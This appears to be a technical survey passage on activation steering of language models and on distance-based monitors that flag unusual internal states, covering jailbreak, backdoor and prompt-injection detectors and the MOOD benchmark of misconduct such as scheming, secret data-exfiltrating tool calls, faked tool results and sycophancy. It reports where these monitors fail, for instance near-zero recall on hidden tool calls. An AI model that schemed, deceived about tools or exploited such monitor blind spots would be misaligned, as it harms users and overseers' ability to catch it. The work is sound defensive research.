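Activations differ in length by layer and by input. They grow longer with depth, so a step of fixed size turns them less at later layers. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much length varies within a layer three-quarters of the way through each of seven models. For the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. For generated tokens, it was 11% to 21% in the instruction-tuned models and 90% in the one base model.

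Dividing the step by the activation's length corrects for r but not for c. It also doesn't account for the fact that the output is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Comparing methods at the same effect

Strength settings don't transfer between tasks. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tried a range of strengths for a method that adds a probe's weights to the activations. The best strength was 8 for reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, 3 for the same task in Llama-3-8B, and 2 for truthfulness in both models. At any single strength, this method would look weak on some tasks and destructive on others.

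It is fairer to adjust each method until it produces the same change in the target concept, and then compare the side effects. One can measure that change by the cosine between the steered activation and s, which requires no text generation. But if s represents the concept badly, equal cosines don't mean equal changes in the concept. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of FishBack by matching the probabilities of the target words. For a trait like flattery, one can instead match a judge's ratings of the generated text, but this takes more work and adds the judge's errors.

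Some methods never reach the target on some inputs. Leaving those inputs out of a comparison can favour a method that succeeds only on easy cases, so the comparison should also report how often each method reached the target.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Rotation methods change only the direction, on the theory that direction carries the concept and changing the length could disrupt the model. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this theory on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Each steering vector was a difference of means over 256 pairs of examples, and all methods in a comparison used the same vector at the same layer.

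They first trained linear probes on the full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, because rescaling removes only the length, which is one number out of thousands. The probes trained on length alone are a more informative test, and their accuracy was between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

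They then compared rotation with addition at the same target cosine γ for every token, so the two methods produced activations that pointed in the same direction and differed only in length. Addition leaves the part of h perpendicular to s unchanged, so it lengthens an activation that starts perpendicular to s by 15% at γ = 0.5 and by 40% at γ = 0.7. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) and lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge benchmark much more than addition did.

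The experiment isolated the effect of length by rotating activations to a fixed cosine and then multiplying them by a constant. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text relative to the unsteered model and the gain on the target task in percentage points.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, same length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Task gain, same length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
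| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The angle matters more than the length. Extra length helps most at γ = 0.7, where the text is badly damaged with or without it and the task gain has already fallen. At γ = 0.3, length makes almost no difference, and steering achieves most of the available gain with far less damage to the text.

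Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to represent the context alongside the concept. This is hard to reconcile with how Llama and Qwen models work, since RMSNorm rescales the activation before each block processes it. The next block therefore receives the same input whether or not the activation is 20% longer. However, later blocks add their outputs to a longer vector, so those outputs change its direction less. If strong steering causes the later blocks to produce bad outputs, this could limit the damage. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

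Another comparison used methods that apply the same push to every token, with the push chosen so that the average cosine matched the target. Restoring the original length after addition made little difference, and it isn't clear why length matters so much less than in the first comparison. A method that rotated every token by the same angle had much higher perplexity at high targets, although it also preserved length. The distribution of cosines across tokens may explain this, because damage rises steeply with the cosine. If half the tokens behaved as they do at 0.3 in the table and half as they do at 0.7, the perplexity ratio would be about 16, twice the ratio if every token were at 0.5.

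For rotation methods, these results support controlling the angle separately for each token, but they don't support the idea that the length must stay exactly the same.

### Least-displacement steering

Several methods choose an edit by minimising the average squared distance that activations move. The choice of metric often has no effect on which edit minimises this distance.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, consider edits of the form Wh + b that give the activations of one class, such as toxic text, the same mean as those of another. They prove that adding the difference of means, the usual steering vector, gives the smallest average squared Euclidean displacement. This edit is optimal for moving a whole population whichever fixed M defines the inner product. Any edit that moves the mean from μ to μ′ must have an average displacement of μ′ − μ, and the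 average of a squared length can't be smaller than the squared length of the average. A constant shift achieves that minimum.

*MidSteer* extends the reasoning from concept erasure to replacing one concept with another. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, look for the affine edit with the least average displacement that gives the activations the same covariance with the source concept's label as they originally had with the target concept's. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the covariances of the activations with the two labels, and let Σ be the covariance of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the solution for one pair of concepts is

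$$h \;\mapsto\; h + \frac{\sigma_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\sigma_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma_1}\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$$

The fraction measures how strongly the source concept is present, so the amount of steering adapts to each activation. As with LEACE, the constraint applies to each coordinate separately, so the solution is the same for every fixed metric M. Σ⁻¹ comes from the constraint and the data, not from the choice of metric.

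In a test of replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, *MidSteer* at strength 5 lowered a classifier's average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while ordinary steering at the same strength raised it to 0.380. *MidSteer* didn't add helpfulness, and the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. A score for preserving four unrelated concepts stayed near 8.5 out of 10 with *MidSteer* but fell to 3.1 with ordinary steering. However, the comparison matches the methods by nominal strength rather than by effect, and ordinary steering at strength 5 reverses the activation's component along the steering vector and makes it four times as large. The optimality theorem for *MidSteer* covers strength 1, not 5.

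The metric matters again when the edit must match the spread of the activations as well as their mean. Many affine maps produce the same mean and covariance, and which of them moves activations least generally depends on M. Singh and colleagues use the map that moves them least in Euclidean distance. Between two Gaussians, this is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least movement. In one dimension, suppose toxic activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and non-toxic ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The map then sends h to 3 + h/2, while matching only the means sends h to h + 3.

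In GPT-2 Large, matching the means lowered the share of prompts that produced a toxic continuation from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariance as well lowered it to 9%. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the means matched and to 30.7 with both matched, so part of the larger reduction may reflect a stronger intervention. A method that combines the outputs of several trained models reached 2% with a perplexity of 27.2, though it needs more computation.

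Rodríguez and colleagues match the distributions one coordinate at a time. In one dimension, the optimal transport map sends each percentile of the first distribution to the same percentile of the second for many cost functions, including squared distance. Their method approximates this map with a straight line for each coordinate. The steering strength runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full approximate map. Strength 1 worked best for reducing toxicity, improving truthfulness and introducing new topics, so the scale is easier to interpret than a bare coefficient. The drawback is that the result depends on the coordinates, because rotating the residual stream would change which numbers the method matches.

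Matching the spread added little to matching the mean in their tests:

| | Toxic continuations, Gemma-2-2B | Toxic continuations, Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-2B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 5.80% | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| Mean only | 0.54% | 1.38% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Mean and spread | 0.56% | 1.35% | 26.0% | 33.2% |

The TruthfulQA figures are for multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the models would write more truthful answers.

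### Protecting common directions or avoiding rare states

The metric does affect the solution when each activation has its own constraint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, rotate each activation to a chosen cosine γ with the steering vector s. Among all activations x that have this cosine and the original length, their method, COAST, looks for the one that minimises

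$$(x - h)^\top S\,(x - h), \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$$

where the average is over activations on general text. This is nearly the reverse of Mahalanobis distance. For activations with mean zero and covariance diag(100, 0.01), a one-unit step costs 100 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, and the squared Mahalanobis distances are the other way round. The argument for COAST's weighting is that directions with large variance represent many active features, so moving along them disturbs more of what the model is using.

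A small experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva supports this. They took a steered activation, held its length and its cosine with s fixed, and rotated the remaining part by 0.2 radians. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% for random directions and by 32% to 43% for principal components, though each figure averages only two cases. Lee and Heimersheim found the same pattern for small errors in GPT-2.

The benefit for steering appears small, however. COAST becomes ordinary rotation when S is the identity, so comparing the two methods tests the metric directly. In refusal experiments on four models, their average success differed by at most about two percentage points, and their average accuracy on six benchmarks by less than half a point. These averages cover rotations of 0° to 180°, so they could hide a difference at useful strengths. At equal success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 points higher than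 plain addition's, but the weighting probably explains little of this, since ordinary rotation performs about as well.

Nguyen and colleagues also report correlations stronger than −0.9 between their measure of damage and benchmark accuracy. But stronger steering increases any measure of displacement and lowers accuracy, so Euclidean distance might have correlated with accuracy just as strongly.

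*In-Distribution Steering* uses Mahalanobis distance to set an upper limit on the strength instead of choosing the direction. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. For each new activation, they add the largest multiple of the steering vector that satisfies

$$d_\Sigma(h + \alpha v, \, \mu_+) \le d_{0.95}$$

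where μ₊ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the collected activations and d₀.₉₅ is the distance that 95% of them fall within. If no multiple satisfies the limit, they choose the one that comes closest. They compute the distance on principal components that cover only 40% of the variance, so movement in the remaining directions doesn't count toward the limit.

The tests included open-ended answers, which GPT-4.1 checked for the desired behaviour. Compared with adding the vector at a fixed strength of 1, the method did better in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, but its perplexity was also higher in 15 of 18. On refusal, the fixed strength produced a larger effect in three of six models and lower perplexity in all six.

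Differences in how strongly each method steered could explain much of the advantage. For Gemma-2-2B, Vogels and colleagues report the average multiple of the steering vector that each method added across layers and tokens. The last two rows give the share of previously unsuccessful answers that steering corrected.

| | Refusal | Hallucination | Short-sighted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average multiple, adaptive | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
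| Average multiple, fixed | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Answers corrected, adaptive | 92% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers corrected, fixed | 93% | 27% | 2% |

The adaptive method's advantage was larger when its dose exceeded the fixed dose by more. A fixed-strength baseline with the same average dose would show how much of the gain comes from the Mahalanobis limit.

### Deciding whether to steer at all

Steering an input that doesn't need it can only cause side effects. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the edit at each token by a probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the token is to resemble the unwanted behaviour. They report that adding this scaling to several existing methods gives a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability. The scaling can improve the result without changing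 the steering direction or metric.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use distance for both decisions. They rescale activations to length 1 and measure the angle between them. They match undesired examples to desired ones, giving more weight to pairs with smaller angles between them. They then move each new activation toward nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. If a prompt is far from both sets of examples, the method weakens or cancels the edit.

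Activation length varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% on TruthfulQA prompts in the four models they studied, so ignoring it is reasonable there, but doing so discards much more variation in a model like Gemma-2-9B. They report better results than earlier methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity, with little loss on unrelated tasks. Several earlier methods improved TruthfulQA scores but substantially lowered scores on knowledge and maths. Their method changes the direction, strength and choice of inputs together, so its overall results don't show what the angular distance contributes.

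### Effects that reverse

Steering can improve the average result and still backfire on many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built vectors from several types of prompt. The vectors all shifted the average answer in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual answers moved the opposite way. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half of the answers did.

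How well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 14B. Part of the variation in steerability came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Vectors transferred to new prompts best when the unsteered model already tended to show the behaviour.

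A better metric can't fix these reversals by itself. Let q be the covector for the measured quantity, such as the log-odds of two answers. The effect of a small step v is q·v. The Jacobian differs between inputs, so q does too. If q is (1, 0.5) for one input and (−0.2, 1) for another, the step (1, 0) has an effect of 1 on the first and −0.2 on the second. Recomputing q for each input solves this, because a small step along M⁻¹q has a positive effect under any inner product M, including the Euclidean one. In methods such as FishBack, recomputing q prevents the reversals, while the Fisher metric only reduces the side effects.

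This solution also requires a quantity computable from the next-token prediction. There is no obvious one for sycophancy or truthfulness over a whole answer, so researchers use a substitute, such as the probability of an answer letter. Gao and colleagues found that some of their vectors encoded the letters instead of the answers' meanings. A better metric would reduce the side effects of such a vector, but the vector would still push the model toward a letter such as B.

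*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering worked better when the activation differences between the matched training examples that define the vector had a higher average cosine. A low average cosine may mean that the examples don't share a single concept, in which case no metric would help. It may also result from cosine being a Euclidean measure. For example, the differences (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but they agree perfectly if the second coordinate has no effect on behaviour. Recomputing the agreement with an output-based metric would help distinguish these cases.

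### How much a better metric could fix

The benefit of a better metric is clearest for narrow tasks. When raising the probability of a known set of words, FishBack usually caused less off-target distortion than the same method with a Euclidean metric. For broader behaviours, the benefit was much smaller in the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of the metric. Weighting by covariance barely changed COAST's results, and matching the spread of each coordinate added at most one point on TruthfulQA. Singh and colleagues' covariance matching had a larger effect, but it also raised perplexity.

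These differences are small compared with a reversal rate of 29% to 43%. For refusal, truthfulness or sycophancy, it therefore makes sense to check that the vector moves most individual answers in the intended direction, then tune its strength, and only then try another metric. The order might change if a vector already controls a behaviour reliably but has unacceptable side effects, since the metric is meant to reduce them.

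The main tests of dual steering, FishBack and manifold steering score single predictions, so they don't show whether the gains last over several sentences. Covariance-based methods have been tested on generated answers and continuations, mostly for refusal and toxicity. Raj, and separately Gao and colleagues, changed sycophancy in open-ended answers with ordinary steering vectors and no special metric. A direct test of how the metric affects longer text would use the same vector with different metrics, match the steering strength by a judge's ratings of whole answers, and compare what else changed.

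## Distance as a detector of unusual internal states

To detect unusual activations, developers choose which layer and tokens to read and collect reference activations from inputs they consider normal. They then measure how far each new activation lies from the reference set and raise an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. The reference set defines what counts as normal, so anything missing from it, such as a language or a file format, may look unusual.

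A conversation has one activation per token, but the detector must produce a single score. Averaging over tokens can hide a brief anomaly in a long text. Many detectors use only the last token's activation, which can contain information from the entire conversation. *AP-OOD* (2026) introduces a detector that learns how much weight to give each token, and reports better detection of unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation.

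Developers usually set the threshold on held-out normal inputs. For a *false-positive rate* of 1%, they choose the score that 1% of those inputs exceed. *Recall* is the share of bad inputs that score above the threshold. Many studies instead report *AUROC*, the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. If every bad input scores above 90% of normal inputs but below the top 10%, the AUROC is 0.9 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

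### Clusters, backgrounds and neighbours

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the reference activations. If the reference inputs come with class labels, one can measure the distance to the nearest class mean instead:

$$s(h) = \min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here Σ is the covariance within classes. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used this score to detect requests that a chatbot was not trained to handle. On a dataset with 150 kinds of known request, the score's AUROC was 0.984, compared with 0.971 for a score based on the classifier's confidence. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests, the Mahalanobis score wrongly rejected 6.8% of the familiar ones, compared with 11.6% for the confidence score. Many of the errors involved requests close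 in meaning to a known one. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a text message because the chatbot was trained to handle requests to send one.

A relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the squared distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to broad background text. If the two reference sets have the same mean and variance along an independent direction, that direction cancels out, which leaves the directions that distinguish the domain from text in general. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested the score on a summariser trained on BBC news. It raised the AUROC for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828. The perplexity of the model's summaries had an AUROC of 0.424, so it tended to rank the unfamiliar articles as more normal than BBC ones.

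The relative score depends on the background text. For a translation model, it ranked legal documents, which shared many words with the training data, as more normal than text from the model's own domain, with an AUROC of 0.389. The plain distance was close to guessing, at 0.511. When background text is available, a classifier trained to separate it from in-domain text is a strong alternative, and reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

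Nearest-neighbour scores don't require fitting a Gaussian. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compare a prompt's neighbourhood with those of safe prompts, using text embeddings from three separate encoders instead of a language model's hidden states. On a set of offensive tweets, their detector caught 95% of the harmful examples with a false-positive rate of 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best baseline. But the safe examples were instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. Their result on an over-refusal benchmark is more convincing, since they report 75% fewer false refusals than with traditional methods.

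Ganguly and colleagues also compared two simple distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic embeddings. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance 0.733. Covariance weighting made a much larger difference here than in most of the steering experiments.

An activation can also be unusually close to the mean, since typical activations lie far from it in high dimensions. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) measures an activation's angle to a reference direction and fits a Gaussian to the angles of normal prompts, so angles much larger or smaller than usual both get high scores.

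### Gradients and the Fisher metric

The pullback Fisher metric measures how much a step changes the output, but not whether the resulting activation is normal. Even in everyday text, a step can change the output a lot without producing an unusual activation. Cavanagh and colleagues found that replacing function words, the small grammatical words that appear in almost every sentence, disrupted predictions more than any other single-token edit.

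*Igeood* (2022) detects anomalies using the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions under the Fisher metric. In its motivating example, this distance separates two groups of data that differ mainly in spread better than Mahalanobis distance does. However, calculating it requires an estimate of the unusual group's spread, which a single new activation can't provide.

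Other scores use the gradient of a loss. *GradNorm*, one of the methods in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), takes the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the prediction and computes its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. For a classifier with C classes, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries is

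$$\left(\sum_y \left| p(y) - \tfrac{1}{C} \right|\right) \left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)$$

so the score is the product of the prediction's confidence and the activation's size. With two classes, the first factor is 0.8 for a prediction of 90% and 10%, and zero for an even split. Normal inputs tend to get *higher* scores because the classifier is more confident about them. A language model may be unsure of the next word in a perfectly ordinary sentence, so this reasoning transfers poorly to single tokens.

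With other losses, unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients instead of smaller ones. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which studies trajectory prediction models, trains a decoder to reconstruct the part of the trajectory that has already happened. The gradients are larger for unfamiliar inputs because the decoder reconstructs them badly.

A gradient score can also use the Fisher metric on a model's *parameters*. Let g be the gradient of an input's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and let F be the covariance of such gradients over the model's own samples. Then $\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g}$ is a Mahalanobis distance for gradients. F is far too large to compute, so *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) uses the size of the gradient in each layer and estimates how common each combination of these sizes is. This method outperformed an earlier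 typicality test for most pairings of image model and dataset.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It pairs each prompt with a compliant reply and compares the resulting gradient with a pattern that jailbreaks share. On Llama 2, this method outperformed a fine-tuned safety classifier on two datasets. Unlike an anomaly score, which measures distance from normal data, it measures similarity to known attacks.

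Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared anomaly scores computed from activations, gradients, sparse autoencoder features and the estimated effects of removing attention heads. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt included a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it included one like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to identify the Bob questions in a set of hard questions.

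An earlier study of such models, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, and detection became worse or no better on every task but one. Even with methods that could use unlabelled test data, their best average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every model and task. Different methods mostly succeeded on the same tasks, and Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with a score based on neighbour density. Detection seems to have depended more on how well the model separated the two modes internally than on the choice of distance.

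### Catching failures that training left out

A fair test of an anomaly detector needs misconduct that is absent from its training data, which is hard to find for commercial safety classifiers trained on vast datasets. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solved this by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, along with general instruction-following data. It excludes seven kinds of misconduct that appear only in the test sets:

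- *Jailbreaks*, in which the assistant complies with a disguised harmful request.
- *Missing tools*, in which it pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- *Hidden tool calls*, in which it secretly does something such as emailing a user's data to a third party.
- *Insecure code*, in which it answers a coding request with vulnerable code.
- *Scheming*, in which its reasoning shows awareness of being tested and plans for a later harmful outcome.
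- *Extreme sycophancy*, in which it flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- *Controlling* replies, in which it tries to direct the user's life.

The main monitor is a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues tested four ways of detecting unfamiliar conversations alongside it. The first was an ensemble of five guard models, scored by the highest of their outputs. The others were the perplexity of a model trained on safe conversations, the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's final-layer activations, and an instruction-tuned model's rating of its own uncertainty. Feng and colleagues added each of the last three scores to the guard model's score with a weight λ, using the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They set all thresholds to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

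The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
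| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Average of all eight** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Average of the seven unfamiliar sets** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 39% to 45%. This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already catches about 90% of the time. Without them, average recall is lower but rises slightly more, from 31% to 39%.

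The ensemble averaged 37.1% over all eight sets and didn't help, because its members made nearly the same judgements. Adding the uncertainty rating raised the average to 41.2%. No method reached 20% on either kind of tool deception or on insecure code. The best result on hidden tool calls, 14.7%, came from an instruction-tuned model that rated conversations against written principles, but it averaged only 18.2% over all sets.

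Adding both detectors to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model gave an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Feng and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection can help more than a 20-fold increase in size. The Gemma results don't support such a strong claim, because the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors reached 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone.

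The gain also depends on the threshold. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. The detector therefore adds least at the strict thresholds that a busy system would need.

More varied training data is another possible remedy. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of misconduct and tested them on the seventh. When the seventh was scheming, recall was 82%, while guard models that had each trained on one additional kind caught 58% between them. The varied training brought no such benefit for sycophancy or controlling replies, and recall on jailbreaks was lower.

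### Where in activation space the detector works

To explain why some sets benefited more than others, Feng and colleagues plotted the principal components of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model's activations. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also fell near this line, and adding Mahalanobis distance improved recall on them only modestly. Examples of tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and recall on them improved the most in relative terms.

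In absolute terms, however, recall rose much more on jailbreaks (from 32% to 54%) and scheming (from 25% to 43%) than on missing tools (from 0.6% to 3.6%) and insecure code (from zero to 3.2%). Being visibly off the line therefore wasn't enough to trigger an alarm. This may be because the two scores are added together, so if the guard model gives some code a very low harm score, that can cancel out a large distance.

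Perplexity has a different weakness because it is averaged over a conversation. Flattery contains many surprising words, which raise the average, but the tool-deception conversations contain only a few surprising tokens, which barely change it.

How much the detector helped depended on which activations it used. The guard model alone had an average recall of 38.8%. Adding a detector based on Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8% when it used the guard model's last-token activation, but only to 39.3% when it averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens, and to 39.4% when it used the last token of the original pretrained model. Training a guard model probably makes the last token's activation more informative about safety, because the classifier uses that activation to produce its verdict.

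MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%, while combining it with perplexity flagged 10.9%. Harmless Swahili was far more unusual by Mahalanobis distance than English-language deception. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set lowered the false-positive rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. This fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but the same detector would presumably have the same problem with the next unfamiliar language.

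### Changes from one layer to the next

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, score how activations *change* between layers. Their reasoning is that a normal input changes the last token's activation smoothly, while an attack forces abrupt changes as the model switches to the attacker's task. For each layer ℓ they compute

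$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{(h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|$$

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of the change on 200 clean examples, and the division is coordinate by coordinate. They standardise the layers' scores and combine them with a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. This makes the small sample workable, because the only full covariance they estimate has 28 to 48 dimensions, one per layer. The price is that the first step depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, since it ignores correlations between them.

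The main test used *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger in the prompt. Each model had 14 versions with different backdoors. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded and the share of clean inputs that the detector blocked. CleanGen is a defence that compares the model's tokens with those of a clean reference model.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
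|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, fingerprints | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| The same, excluding one backdoor | 4.2% | – | – | 1.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded, CleanGen | 1.3% | 3.7% | 12.3% | – |
| Clean inputs blocked, fingerprints | 12.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

Min and colleagues exclude one backdoor on each of two models because those models misbehaved on clean inputs too. That is reasonable for studying hidden backdoors, but someone deploying a model wouldn't know to make the exclusion. More generally, the approach is weak when a model already misbehaves on the reference inputs, because that misbehaviour becomes part of what counts as normal.

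The same method, recalibrated where necessary, caught 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks, 62% to 100% of a milder family, and 66% to 99% of jailbreaks built by adding an optimised string of characters. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process. The method caught every injection written as ordinary text, but its detection rate for code hidden among other code ranged from 43% on Llama to 100% on the largest Qwen model.

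The strongest signals appeared in early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for injections and mostly later layers for backdoors, so no single layer would have covered all three. Min and colleagues attribute the early-layer signal to unusual token patterns, which suggests that the detector partly responds to the odd wording of jailbreaks and not only to the misconduct that follows.

The false alarm rate on clean inputs in the backdoor tests was 12% to 16%, above the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration sample. The calibration examples also had to match the application, because general instructions didn't work as a reference for email or questions about code.

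### Many kinds of normal

Safe inputs don't form a single cluster, because they range from recipes to legal questions to Python scripts. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) therefore look for several clusters of safe inputs, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. On some of their models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active on a typical input, and similar inputs share many of them. On three of the models, about 20 dimensions account for 90% of the variance within a typical cluster of safe inputs.

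FreqMask, the simpler of the two methods, groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. A new input's score is the sum of its absolute differences from the nearest cluster centre over those features. LearnedMask adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and scores an input by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs its activation.

They tested the methods on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks. The table averages their results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

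| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of several Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD, a learned detector | 0.491 | 6% |
| FreqMask | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Replacing a single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians hardly changed AUROC, but at a fixed threshold the mixture caught 61% of unsafe inputs, 13 percentage points more than the single Gaussian. LearnedMask, which uses sparse features, was only about one point better than the mixture. On Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, no unsupervised method reached an AUROC of 0.8.

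The evidence that sparsity has to be *local* is mixed. When FreqMask used a separate set of features for each cluster, its average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. LearnedMask does well with a separate mask for each cluster, but it also changes the autoencoder and the scoring rule.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

An anomaly detector finds misconduct only if misconduct is less typical of the reference data than ordinary use is. Unfamiliar but harmless inputs weaken that assumption. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, FreqMask's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, which means the detector ranked a harmless input as more suspicious than a harmful one more than half the time.

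They corrected this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. This works because the harmful and the new harmless inputs fall into different clusters. But the rescaling used examples of both, so the corrected figures don't show how the detector would handle a third kind of harmless text or a new kind of attack.

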